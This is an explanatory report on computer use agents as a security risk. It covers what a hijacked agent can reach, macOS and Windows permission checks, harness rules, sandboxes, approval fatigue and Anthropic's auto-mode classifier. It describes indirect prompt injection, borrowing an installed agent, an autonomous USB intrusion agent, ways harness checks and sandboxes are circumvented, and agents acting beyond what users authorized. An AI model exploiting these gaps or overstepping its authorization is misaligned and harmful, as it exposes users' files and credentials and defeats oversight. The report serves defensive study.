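# Computer use agents as an attack surface: what a hijacked agent can reach on a computer, and how it is detected and contained

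## What is a computer use agent, and what does post-exploitation mean?

A computer use agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. It can read and edit files, run commands, or operate applications through the screen, mouse and keyboard. People use these agents to write software, sort documents, fill in forms and build spreadsheets. An agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it, so it can open much of what that person can. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets that access too, so security researchers now count installed agents as part of a computer's attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder can try to break in or extend their access.

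*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a control system. At each step $t$, the agent has a goal $g$ from the user, a set of constraints $c$, an observation $o_t$ of the computer and an internal state $h_t$ carried from earlier steps. From these it produces an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$. The observation is partial, since a screenshot or a file shows only a small piece of the machine. It is also only partly trustworthy, because the same stream can carry the user's wishes, harmless page text and text that an attacker wrote. Because the agent's output is an action, a mistake that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can delete a file or leak a secret.

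### One turn of the agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent is a large language model, a program that receives text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot operate a computer by itself. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes a coding agent as a harness for such a model. The harness is ordinary software that offers the model a list of tools, carries out the model's requests, and applies the permission rules. Anthropic likewise describes its own coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model.

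*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a full turn of Codex, OpenAI's agent. Suppose the user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt containing descriptions of the available tools, standing instructions, a note of which folder the agent is working in and, at the end, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which normally runs on a remote server.

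The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and says what to do with it. Here the first reply might be a tool call to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Now that the prompt includes the README, the next reply can be a tool call to make an edit. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and Bolin notes that one turn could include hundreds of calls.

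The user sees and specifies very little of what the agent does. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests" without naming a file or a command. The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Everything a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's request. OpenAI's interface labels messages with roles that carry different weight, and developers train models to respect such differences, so Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) slightly overstate the problem when they argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell these inputs apart. But this training can fail, and then only the harness can stop a bad request from reaching the machine. Plaskett (2026) makes the same point in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, arguing that if the model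 emits a dangerous tool call, the harness has to stop it.

### Files, commands and the screen

Agents act on a computer in three main ways. One is through file tools, which read, search, write or edit particular files. Another is through a command shell, a text interface for starting programs, installing software or contacting other machines. The shell is broader than file tools because an agent with access to it can request any of these actions. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Google's Gemini CLI all work with both files and commands. As of November 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code as able to do anything the user can do from the command line. Permission rules determine which of those actions need the user's approval.

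With screen control, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, the model replies with an action such as "left click" and a pair of coordinates, and the harness performs the click. The version in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, dated August 2026, has 17 such actions, including scrolling, typing and zooming in on small text. OpenAI's *Computer Use* recommends screen control for jobs that can't be done well through files and commands, such as changing a setting that exists only in a menu. According to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex had screen control first on macOS and then, from 29 May 2026, on Windows.

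Many products mix the three. One example is Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for general office work, which runs them in different places. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop and the file tools run directly on the user's computer, while shell commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The security company Pluto Security analyzed the product and found that screen control runs outside the virtual machine, on the real desktop.

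Chen and colleagues do not rank the three by danger. A shell command packs many steps into one request and usually carries more direct authority over files and networks, but it is also easier to log and inspect. A click means little by itself, but it can confirm the deletion of an account. The categories also overlap, since an agent that can type into a terminal window can run shell commands. OpenAI bars Codex's screen control from terminal applications for this reason, and Anthropic lets Claude click in them but not type.

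The number of people running such agents grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published on 2 June, counted more than 5 million weekly users of Codex. About a fifth were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. By 30 September, OpenAI was reporting over 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a related product for office work, combined, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes a second product. The name Codex also covers both a cloud service and a program on the user's machine, so the number of computers with an agent installed is probably lower than either figure.

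The growth is not in much doubt. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found from OpenAI's usage data that active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which must limit how closely anyone watches each one. For Claude Code, the available measure is revenue, which 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts at about $2.5 billion a year in February and over $14 billion by June.

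### Footholds and what comes after

In security, an endpoint is a computer that people work on, such as a laptop or desktop. An intruder gains a foothold when they are first able to run something on it. They might do this through a malicious attachment, a stolen password or a tampered software package. A foothold by itself is often of little use, because the machine may hold no interesting files and the intruder may lose the connection at the next restart.

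Post-exploitation is the work of turning that foothold into something valuable. The standard vocabulary for it comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK groups behaviour into tactics, each of which is a goal the intruder is pursuing. Six of them matter most for agents:

- Discovery: finding out what is on the machine, who uses it and what it connects to.
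- Credential access: stealing passwords, keys and login tokens.
- Collection: gathering the files, messages or images the intruder wants.
- Persistence: keeping access through restarts, updates and changed passwords.
- Command and control: sending instructions to the machine and getting answers back.
- Exfiltration: moving the collected data out.

The order varies, and intruders often return to discovery when they reach something new. Other tactics include lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another. Several of these goals involve actions that look innocent individually. The agent fixing the failing tests also searched folders, opened files it had not seen before, ran programs and exchanged data with a remote server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), the security software that watches what programs do, has to distinguish this legitimate work from an intrusion.

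### The confused deputy

The idea that best explains the risk appears in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

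The compiler had used its legitimate rights for someone who lacked them, without anyone breaking in. This is called the confused deputy problem. Hardy's remedy was to pass access rights along with the request. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler the right to write to that file, and the compiler uses only that right for the job.

Personal computers instead run mostly on ambient authority, which means that a program's access depends on who started it, whether or not the task needs that access. A text editor that an accountant opens to write a letter can usually also open the accountant's tax records. People tolerate this because what an editor does depends mostly on its code and its user's commands. An agent's next action also depends on the text it has just read, which its owner may not have written or even seen.

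The compiler confused its own rights with the user's, whereas an agent typically has only its owner's rights but takes instructions from several sources. Li and colleagues write that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's request, a tool result or a downloaded add-on. They compare this to "ring 0", the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system. The comparison holds in that agents have no lower internal level where untrusted material has fewer rights, though an ordinary user's account lacks the powers of that core.

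Li and colleagues support this by comparing a checklist of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks with what five agent systems offer. Only 11 carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. They based the count largely on documentation, source code and earlier research, but they also tested 25 of the mechanisms in experiments on three coding agents, which changed their verdict on two. They accept that approval prompts and sandboxes (limits the operating system enforces on a program) narrow an agent's authority from the outside.

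### Misled, borrowed or brought along

People use the phrase "AI agent attack" for three quite different situations.

Indirect prompt injection is the clearest example of the confused deputy problem. An outsider plants instructions in a web page, document or code project, and an agent follows them when it reads them while working on its owner's request. The outsider can do this without already having access to the computer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such instructions even when they conflict with the user's. The company trains the model to resist them and scans screenshots for them, but still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

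An intruder who already has a foothold can instead use the agent that the owner installed. Hand (2026) argued in *cua-kit* in January that this possibility had received too little attention, given how common coding agents had become on developers' machines. Hardy's story fits this case less well, because the intruder is often already running under the owner's account and could open many of the same files without an agent. The agent is worth using only if it offers something beyond that access.

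An intruder can also bring their own agent. Palisade Research's *Hacking Cable* describes a USB device that puts an AI agent on a computer, where the agent explores, takes data out and spreads to other machines without a person directing it. One engineer built it in a week, and Palisade Research says a run costs less than a dollar. These figures don't measure how often the attack would succeed against a well-defended network. Defending against it is a fairly familiar job, because the agent is an unauthorized program on the machine.

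A misled or borrowed agent gives them no such clue. Such a steered agent is a legitimate program that the owner installed and perhaps uses every day, but it is doing what someone else wants. An agent can also be misled first and then borrowed. Planted text may lead it to run something that gives an outsider a foothold, and the outsider can then use the same agent directly.

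## What can an agent reach once it is installed?

A hijacked agent can use whatever access the operating system allows it, which depends mainly on the account it runs under. The agent's harness may restrict it further through approval rules.

### What comes with the user's account

On Linux and Windows, a program normally runs with the rights of the user who started it. When the program tries to open a file, the system checks those rights against the file's permissions, so the program can read any file the user can. Anything the program starts gets the same rights. If an agent runs a script and the script calls another tool, that tool can also open whatever the user can.

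An installed agent can reach the user's documents. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) also lists browser cookies, which keep a person logged in to websites; SSH keys, which let someone log in to other computers without typing a password; API tokens, which let a program use an online service in someone's name; and access to a company's internal services. These extend the agent's reach beyond the computer it runs on. For example, a key to a company's server may open everything on that server.

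An agent that can open a file can't always use what is in it. For example, browsers encrypt saved passwords and cookies, and some keys need a passphrase. But an agent that can operate the browser doesn't need to decrypt anything, because the browser is already logged in to the user's accounts.

Without administrator rights, an account normally can't open other users' private files, change the operating system's own folders, install drivers or turn off security software. On Windows, even an administrator's programs usually start with ordinary rights, and the system asks for consent before granting more. On Linux, the user typically has to enter a password to grant administrator rights.

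These barriers protect the machine better than they protect the person using it. Much of what an intruder wants from a laptop, such as documents, keys and logged-in sessions, belongs to the user, so the intruder can reach it without administrator rights. The barriers also help little if the owner started the agent from a window that already had those rights.

### How much of that access a task uses

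Huang and colleagues tried to measure the gap between what an agent can reach and what it needs. They built TClone, which copies a running desktop so that an agent can work in the copy. To show why an agent shouldn't inherit everything, they recorded the files and system calls that an agent called Agent S3 used on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop jobs in browsers, office programs, media players and coding tools. They did the same for a person. A system call is a program's request to the operating system's core, for example to open a file or start another program.

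The unrestricted machine gave access to more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. In performing the tasks, the agent and the person each used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

The figure of 100,000 is a loose measure of what an agent can reach. It covers the whole file system, and most files on a Linux desktop are program libraries, icons and other material with nothing secret in them. It may also include files that an ordinary account can't open. The number of system calls is a loose measure too, because the system still checks the user's rights when a program makes one. But a real computer could hold far more private material than a benchmark desktop, such as years of mail and tax returns.

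The measurement also works best for routine jobs in common applications. Huang and colleagues note that agents use automation tools, such as Python scripts, that people don't use directly, so recording a person at work misses some of what an agent needs. Installing software and configuring the system were harder still, because they need irregular and sometimes privileged access across the file system.

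None of this does much to narrow a gap of several orders of magnitude. As the paper points out, a browser or editor task rarely needs SSH keys, cloud credentials or unrelated projects.

### What macOS adds

macOS starts with the same file permissions and puts more checks on top. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, an explainer from a website about Macs, separates them. File permissions apply to every program alike. System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, keeps system files closed even to root, the account with full administrator powers. Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which took its current form in 2018, decides which applications may read private data.

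Full Disk Access is the broadest TCC grant for files. Apple describes it as access to all files on a user's Mac, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups, and some administrative settings for all users. An application with Full Disk Access must still pass the other checks, so it can't open a file whose permissions exclude the user.

Without that grant, TCC restricts access to only certain places. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy*, a series of articles on macOS 26.4 from April 2026, lists the usual ones: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive and other cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. The company could find no complete official list.

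These places don't include the hidden folders where command-line tools tend to keep their keys, or a folder of code projects directly in the home folder. For such files, a Mac behaves much like a Linux machine. TCC could therefore stop an agent from reading a letter in Documents but not from reading a key to a company's servers.

According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor now scans my entire hard drive (MacOS)*, agents can read anywhere the user's account can, so if someone opens a broad top-level folder, the agent's file search can spread from there to unexpected places. The reply recommends opening only the project folder in use.

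### How a read request reaches TCC

When a program tries to list a protected folder or read a file in it, macOS first passes the request to a sandbox service, which then checks with TCC whether to allow it. The Eclectic Light Company found that the service intercepts requests even from the many Mac applications that don't run in Apple's App Sandbox, the set of limits that App Store applications must accept.

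TCC must determine which application the request belongs to. Many programs, including most command-line tools, have no window in which to show a permission dialog, so TCC follows the attribution chain, the series of programs that started one another, until it reaches an application it can treat as responsible for the request. TCC then uses the privacy grants of this application, called the responsible process.

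Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, an older post from a maker of programming tools, demonstrates this with a small program that reads the user's calendar. When the program was opened from Finder, the Mac's file browser, it requested access in its own name. When it was started from iTerm, a terminal application, the dialog named iTerm instead. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, was also the responsible process for a program launched from it. A parent program can give up this responsibility when it starts another program, so which program is responsible depends partly on how developers built the parent.

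Granting Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's built-in command window, gives the same access to every tool started there. If an owner granted it a year ago for a backup script and now runs an agent in Terminal, the agent and the commands it runs get that access too. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving the access on longer than necessary, partly because criminals trick people into pasting malicious commands into Terminal.

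Replies on product forums conflict on whether to grant agents Full Disk Access. In *Permission issue of antigravity on Mac*, a user reported that macOS was blocking commands from Google's Antigravity agent, and a reply asked whether they had tried enabling Full Disk Access. A reply on Cursor's forum recommended leaving it off, because turning it on would let Cursor read everything and only hide the prompts. Full Disk Access fixes the interruption, but it gives the agent access to much more than the one folder that caused it.

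### Reading, writing and opening by choice

TCC is meant to protect private information, so it mostly governs reading. In The Eclectic Light Company's tests, a small application could save files in protected folders without the user's consent, wherever ordinary file permissions allowed it. But according to the site's explainer, macOS should ask before a program saves a file in such a folder. The tests are better evidence for macOS 26.4 because they show what the system did.

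The Eclectic Light Company found that on removable and network drives, saving needed consent as well as reading, and consent to either covered both. But for the Documents folder on the Mac's own disk, a TCC refusal stops an agent from reading the contents, while the agent may still be able to save a file there.

TCC also treats a user's choice of a file as permission to access it, for example when the user selects it in an Open dialog or drags it onto an application. That permission can last longer than the user expects, according to an analysis quoted by the Mac developer Michael Tsai in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*. An application may have unrestricted access to a protected folder while the settings show it as blocked or don't list it, so the settings are an incomplete guide to what an agent can read.

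### One document, opened four ways

Suppose a user keeps a contract in Documents and asks an agent to summarize it. The user owns the file, so ordinary file permissions allow the read in every case below. The order of the other checks on the Mac comes from logs that The Eclectic Light Company recorded with its test application on macOS 26.4.

First, the user starts the agent from Terminal, which does not have Full Disk Access. When the agent tries to read the contract, the sandbox service requests approval from TCC. TCC follows the chain from the agent to Terminal, finds that Terminal lacks Full Disk Access, and then checks whether it has a grant for Documents. If the user allowed this earlier, the agent gets the file. If the user refused it or later switched it off, the read fails without a dialog. If the user has never decided, a dialog asks whether Terminal may access Documents. Clicking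 Allow gives the agent the contract, but it also opens the rest of Documents to other tools that the user runs from Terminal.

If Terminal does have Full Disk Access, TCC still finds Terminal at the end of the chain when the sandbox service makes the same request. But the Full Disk Access check now passes, so the agent gets the file and the user sees no dialog. Full Disk Access overrides even an earlier refusal of access to Documents.

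If the agent runs as its own application, the chain ends at the agent. TCC checks whether the agent has Full Disk Access, then whether it has access to Documents, and does not use Terminal's grants. Any dialog names the agent, so the user can deny it access without affecting other tools. Shell commands that the agent runs normally use its grants too.

A developer ran into this separation in February 2026 with the Claude agent in Xcode 26.3, Apple's programming environment. *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, by drewolbrich, describes how TCC had recorded the agent separately from Xcode. The developer had accidentally refused the agent access to the Desktop, so it couldn't read files there, although Xcode's ordinary Claude assistant could. A separate identity gives the owner finer control in principle, but the agent didn't appear in the relevant privacy settings, and the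 developer ended up editing TCC's records by hand.

Under an ordinary user account, Windows checks whether the account may read the contract and, since it may, opens the file. Windows has traditionally applied no second check like TCC's to conventional desktop programs, and it makes no difference whether the user started the agent from a command window or as its own application. Windows would block the agent if it ran under a separate account without access to the file.

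### What screen access adds

An agent that works through the screen needs to see other applications and operate them. macOS has traditionally had separate permissions for this. Screen Recording lets an application capture what other applications display. Accessibility, which Apple designed for assistive technology such as screen readers, lets an application inspect other applications' windows and use their controls.

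Together, the two grants can make the file restrictions much less useful, even though neither opens files directly. For example, an agent without Full Disk Access can't read the folder where Mail stores messages, but Mail can. If the agent can open a message in Mail and see the window, it gets the text anyway, and if it can click and type, it may be able to send a reply. This is another confused deputy problem, because Mail uses its own access on the agent's behalf. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* similarly explains that accessibility and automation require permission to help prevent them from circumventing other protections.

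Screen Recording alone mainly exposes whatever is on display, such as an open document or a login code in a notification. Accessibility is more powerful because it also lets the agent change things. The agent can use an application in which the owner has already logged in, and its activity may be indistinguishable to the service from the owner's normal session.

### What macOS 27 changed

Apple released macOS 27 (Golden Gate) on 14 September 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate* (2026). It tightened access to application containers, the folders in which many applications keep their data, according to the release notes quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Previously, a program that tried to read another developer's container triggered a dialog. macOS 27 refuses by default without asking, and the user has to allow the access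 in settings. A hurried user can no longer click Allow in that dialog, but an agent may now report that a file is missing when macOS has refused access to it.

The new version also extends similar protection to some applications outside the App Sandbox. An analysis quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that Terminal could no longer open the folder where the Firefox browser keeps its user profiles, but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. The protection depends on a built-in list of applications, which Apple can apparently update. This makes browser data safer, but owners have no obvious way to tell which of their applications are on the list.

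Apple also moved the database in which TCC stores a user's choices. According to the analysis, this is an improvement because an attacker with Full Disk Access could previously have changed the user's privacy settings. But applications had been testing for Full Disk Access by trying to read the old database, and that test no longer works, according to *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. An Apple engineer confirmed that there is no general replacement, so the maker of an agent can't reliably warn users that it has more access than it needs.

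Apple also changed company-managed Macs, where administrators could previously grant Accessibility to an application without involving the user. *WWDC26 app management updates*, which Apple published before the release, describes a consent prompt that replaces this, with Allow as the default button. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, the makers of a security product objected that users could now refuse a permission the product needs. An Apple engineer said the change was deliberate. In tests of the fifth beta, administrators could still grant Full Disk Access, which lets an application reach nearly all of a user's files, without the user's consent.

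The released macOS 27.2 put screen control under a single switch called Device Control and Data Access, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). The switch covered sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any application, among other things. Someone who wanted an agent to click a few buttons in a spreadsheet had to grant all of these permissions.

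Apple announced further changes on 2 October, citing the dangers of AI agents. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, agreed that agents are dangerous but disputed Apple's suggestion that Full Disk Access exists for backup software. Voorhees had given it to application launchers, a news reader and a football game. Many Mac users may be just as used to granting it, and so less likely to stop and think before giving it to an agent.

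The changes appeared in November in the second beta of macOS 27.3, which was still in beta on 18 November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, found that the default button now lets the user choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user has to confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. But an application can't tell macOS which folders it needs, so the user has to find out which ones and select them by hand. The user also can't give an application read-only access to a folder.

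The beta also splits the screen-control permission into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for automation. The automation permission lets the user choose which applications an agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages. The user can also have macOS ask every time. An indicator appears while one application is controlling another. An application with the unrestricted version of this permission can still see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke, according to an Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

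Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, found the new screens confusing. The unrestricted version apparently doesn't grant Full Disk Access, although its dialog looks as if it does. An application could still reach some of the same data by controlling other applications. Viticci expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give agents such as Codex and Claude full access anyway, and has some sympathy for the complaint that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access without the same process.

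Despite its new dialogs, the beta leaves permissions that a user granted before the update in effect, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access will keep it until the user revokes it.

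## What do the agent's own settings and approval prompts hold back?

The harness applies its settings on top of the operating system's checks. For each tool call, it can run the call, refuse it or show the owner an approval prompt. It can block access that the user's account has, but it can't grant access that the account lacks.

Course slides from UT Austin sort the settings of Claude Code and Codex by what the agent can touch and when it must ask for approval. An operating-system sandbox limits what the agent can touch. The harness's own rules cover both access and approval, but only for requests that pass through the harness in a form it recognizes.

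### How the harness evaluates a rule

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a tool call run without approval, an ask rule requires a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation of 25 November 2026, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, regardless of how specific the rules are.

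Suppose a developer wants an agent to list the files in Amazon's cloud storage but do nothing else there. The developer writes an allow rule for the listing command and a deny rule for every command of Amazon's cloud tool. When the agent requests the listing, both rules match, but the harness checks the deny rule first and refuses. Changing the deny rule to an ask rule wouldn't create the exception either, because the harness would then prompt for every command of the tool, including the listing.

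Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that uses a different order, checking deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. With an allow rule for the listing and an ask rule for the rest, that agent would run the listing without a prompt. Both products check deny rules first, so deny rules are safer to rely on when moving between them.

One request can also chain several commands. Claude Code runs the chain without a prompt only if every part has approval, but it blocks the whole chain if any part matches a deny rule.

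Deny rules are strongest when an organization sets them centrally. The University of Vermont tells its staff that they can't override these rules. But according to Anthropic, on a machine without centrally managed settings or a company login, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

### A request, a check and a limit

An owner can keep an agent away from a folder of SSH keys in three ways, some much stronger than others.

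The weakest restriction is a request to the model, which the owner can write in an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Anthropic explains that such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If the model misjudges the situation or follows text that someone else planted, the harness will still carry out a read that the instructions forbid.

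When a deny rule covers a folder, the harness blocks Claude Code's file tools from opening it, along with common shell commands that the harness recognizes as reading files there. But the harness checks a shell command by its text, and a program can open files that the text doesn't name. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule about a command isn't a security boundary around the program that the command starts.

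A sandbox makes the operating system enforce the limit while the program runs, however the command is worded. The limit also applies to any programs the command starts. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so if a restriction is set only there, the file tools can still read the keys. An owner who turns on the sandbox and writes a deny rule gets both kinds of protection, because Claude Code adds the denied folder to the sandbox's own limits, as Anthropic described in May 2026.

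### Permission modes

The permission mode decides what happens to requests that no rule covers. Anthropic listed these modes for Claude Code on 24 November 2026:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and exploring. File edits wait until the user approves a plan. |
| Manual | Reading in the project folder and commands that only read. |
| Don't ask | The same, plus whatever the owner approved in advance. The harness refuses everything else. |
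| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file operations in the project folder. |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones. |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review. |

Deny rules still apply in the last of these modes. Checks on a few drastic actions, such as deleting the user's home folder, also apply by default. Anthropic advises using this mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine without internet access. Codex has an equivalent mode called Full Access.

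Plan mode instructs the model not to edit anything, and the harness normally enforces this by blocking edits. If the user started a terminal session with bypass mode available, the harness doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks. The model still has its instructions, but any edit it attempts will run.

The modes also restrict changes more than reading. In auto mode, Claude Code's file tools can read outside the project folder without approval, except that the harness prompts the user the first time. One of the answers allows all such reads from then on. After that, the agent can read most of what the user's account can, including keys, unless the owner has written a deny rule. The remaining safeguards mostly limit what the agent does with what it has read.

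### Which sandboxes are on by default

In May 2026, Plaskett compared Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security company NCC Group and found that the command-line version of Claude Code had its sandbox off by default and relied on permission rules. The sandbox was still off by default according to Anthropic's documentation of 21 October.

When the owner turns the sandbox on, shell commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the owner has added. Reading is much less restricted. In May, sandboxed commands could by default read the whole computer except certain denied folders, according to Anthropic. An owner who wants to keep commands from reading keys or tax records therefore has to block those files explicitly.

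Cursor's editor for macOS, by contrast, had its sandbox on from the start. The agent could write files and run programs inside the project folder without prompts, but it had to ask before reaching outside the folder or contacting a network address that wasn't on a trusted list. Cursor's command-line agent, a separate product, offered four settings, ranging from a sandbox with a short list of permitted addresses to no sandbox.

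Codex limits the agent through two settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask. An owner who is tired of prompts can relax the approval policy without changing the sandbox.

The protection also varies with the operating system. On macOS, all three products build their sandboxes on Seatbelt, a framework that comes with the system. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap. Codex has sandbox code for Windows too. As of October, Claude Code's sandbox worked on Windows only inside WSL2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows, and Claude Code ran commands without a sandbox when started directly in Windows.

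On Linux, a missing component can keep the sandbox from starting. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox. An owner can set Claude Code to exit instead, which Anthropic suggests for organizations that require sandboxing.

These sandboxes may not cover the whole agent. Plaskett found that the products typically sandbox the shell, while other tools may run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the file tools, screen control and local MCP servers (connectors that give an agent tools or data from other systems) all run outside it. Screen control also runs outside the sandbox in Claude Cowork.

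All three products also allow requests to leave the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the model may request to run it again without the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode, the second model decides in auto mode, and the command runs without approval in bypass mode. Unless the owner switches this option off, the operating system's limit therefore depends on the approval step.

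### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt protects the computer only if the person reads it. People who see dozens of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, start to click without reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

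A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they do pay attention to some dialogs. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

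Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers were working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers with their own files at stake might do better. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The practice environment explains less of this drop, because the stakes hadn't changed.

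Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly any program run. With a rule that broad, the harness may show few approval prompts even in manual mode.

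A sandbox can replace some approval prompts, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need a person's approval. Anthropic presented its sandbox as a way to let Claude work within set limits without permission prompts. But the user has to define those limits, and some tools don't work within them.

### How auto mode replaces the prompt

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow an action by judging whether it is safe and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By 24 November, according to Anthropic, it was the built-in default on every plan for terminal sessions and the Visual Studio Code extension. Exceptions include sessions at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

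For each request, the harness first applies the owner's rules, except allow rules broad enough to let almost any program run. It then approves most read-only actions, along with edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

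The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because a model can produce a persuasive justification for a bad action. It also removes what the tools returned, because an outsider's instructions would appear there. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send a file of passwords to an unknown address, which the user didn't ask for, the classifier receives that tool call but not the page. A separate scanner checks what the tools return and warns the agent about suspicious text.

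Anthropic published how often the classifier blocks harmless actions (false alarms) and lets dangerous ones through (misses) at both stages.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

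The second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this because constant interruptions would push people back to bypass mode.

The 17% figure comes from cases where the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorized. With only 52 such cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

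Later tests found lower miss rates. The 89% from the tester study means a miss rate of 11%. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, then inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set it hadn't. These rates come from different mixtures of dangerous actions, so they don't show a steady improvement since March.

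Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In July, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, Codex's system for automatic approval. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks at all. The classifier therefore had almost nothing left to block, and the result is little evidence of how well it works. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published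 the comparison.

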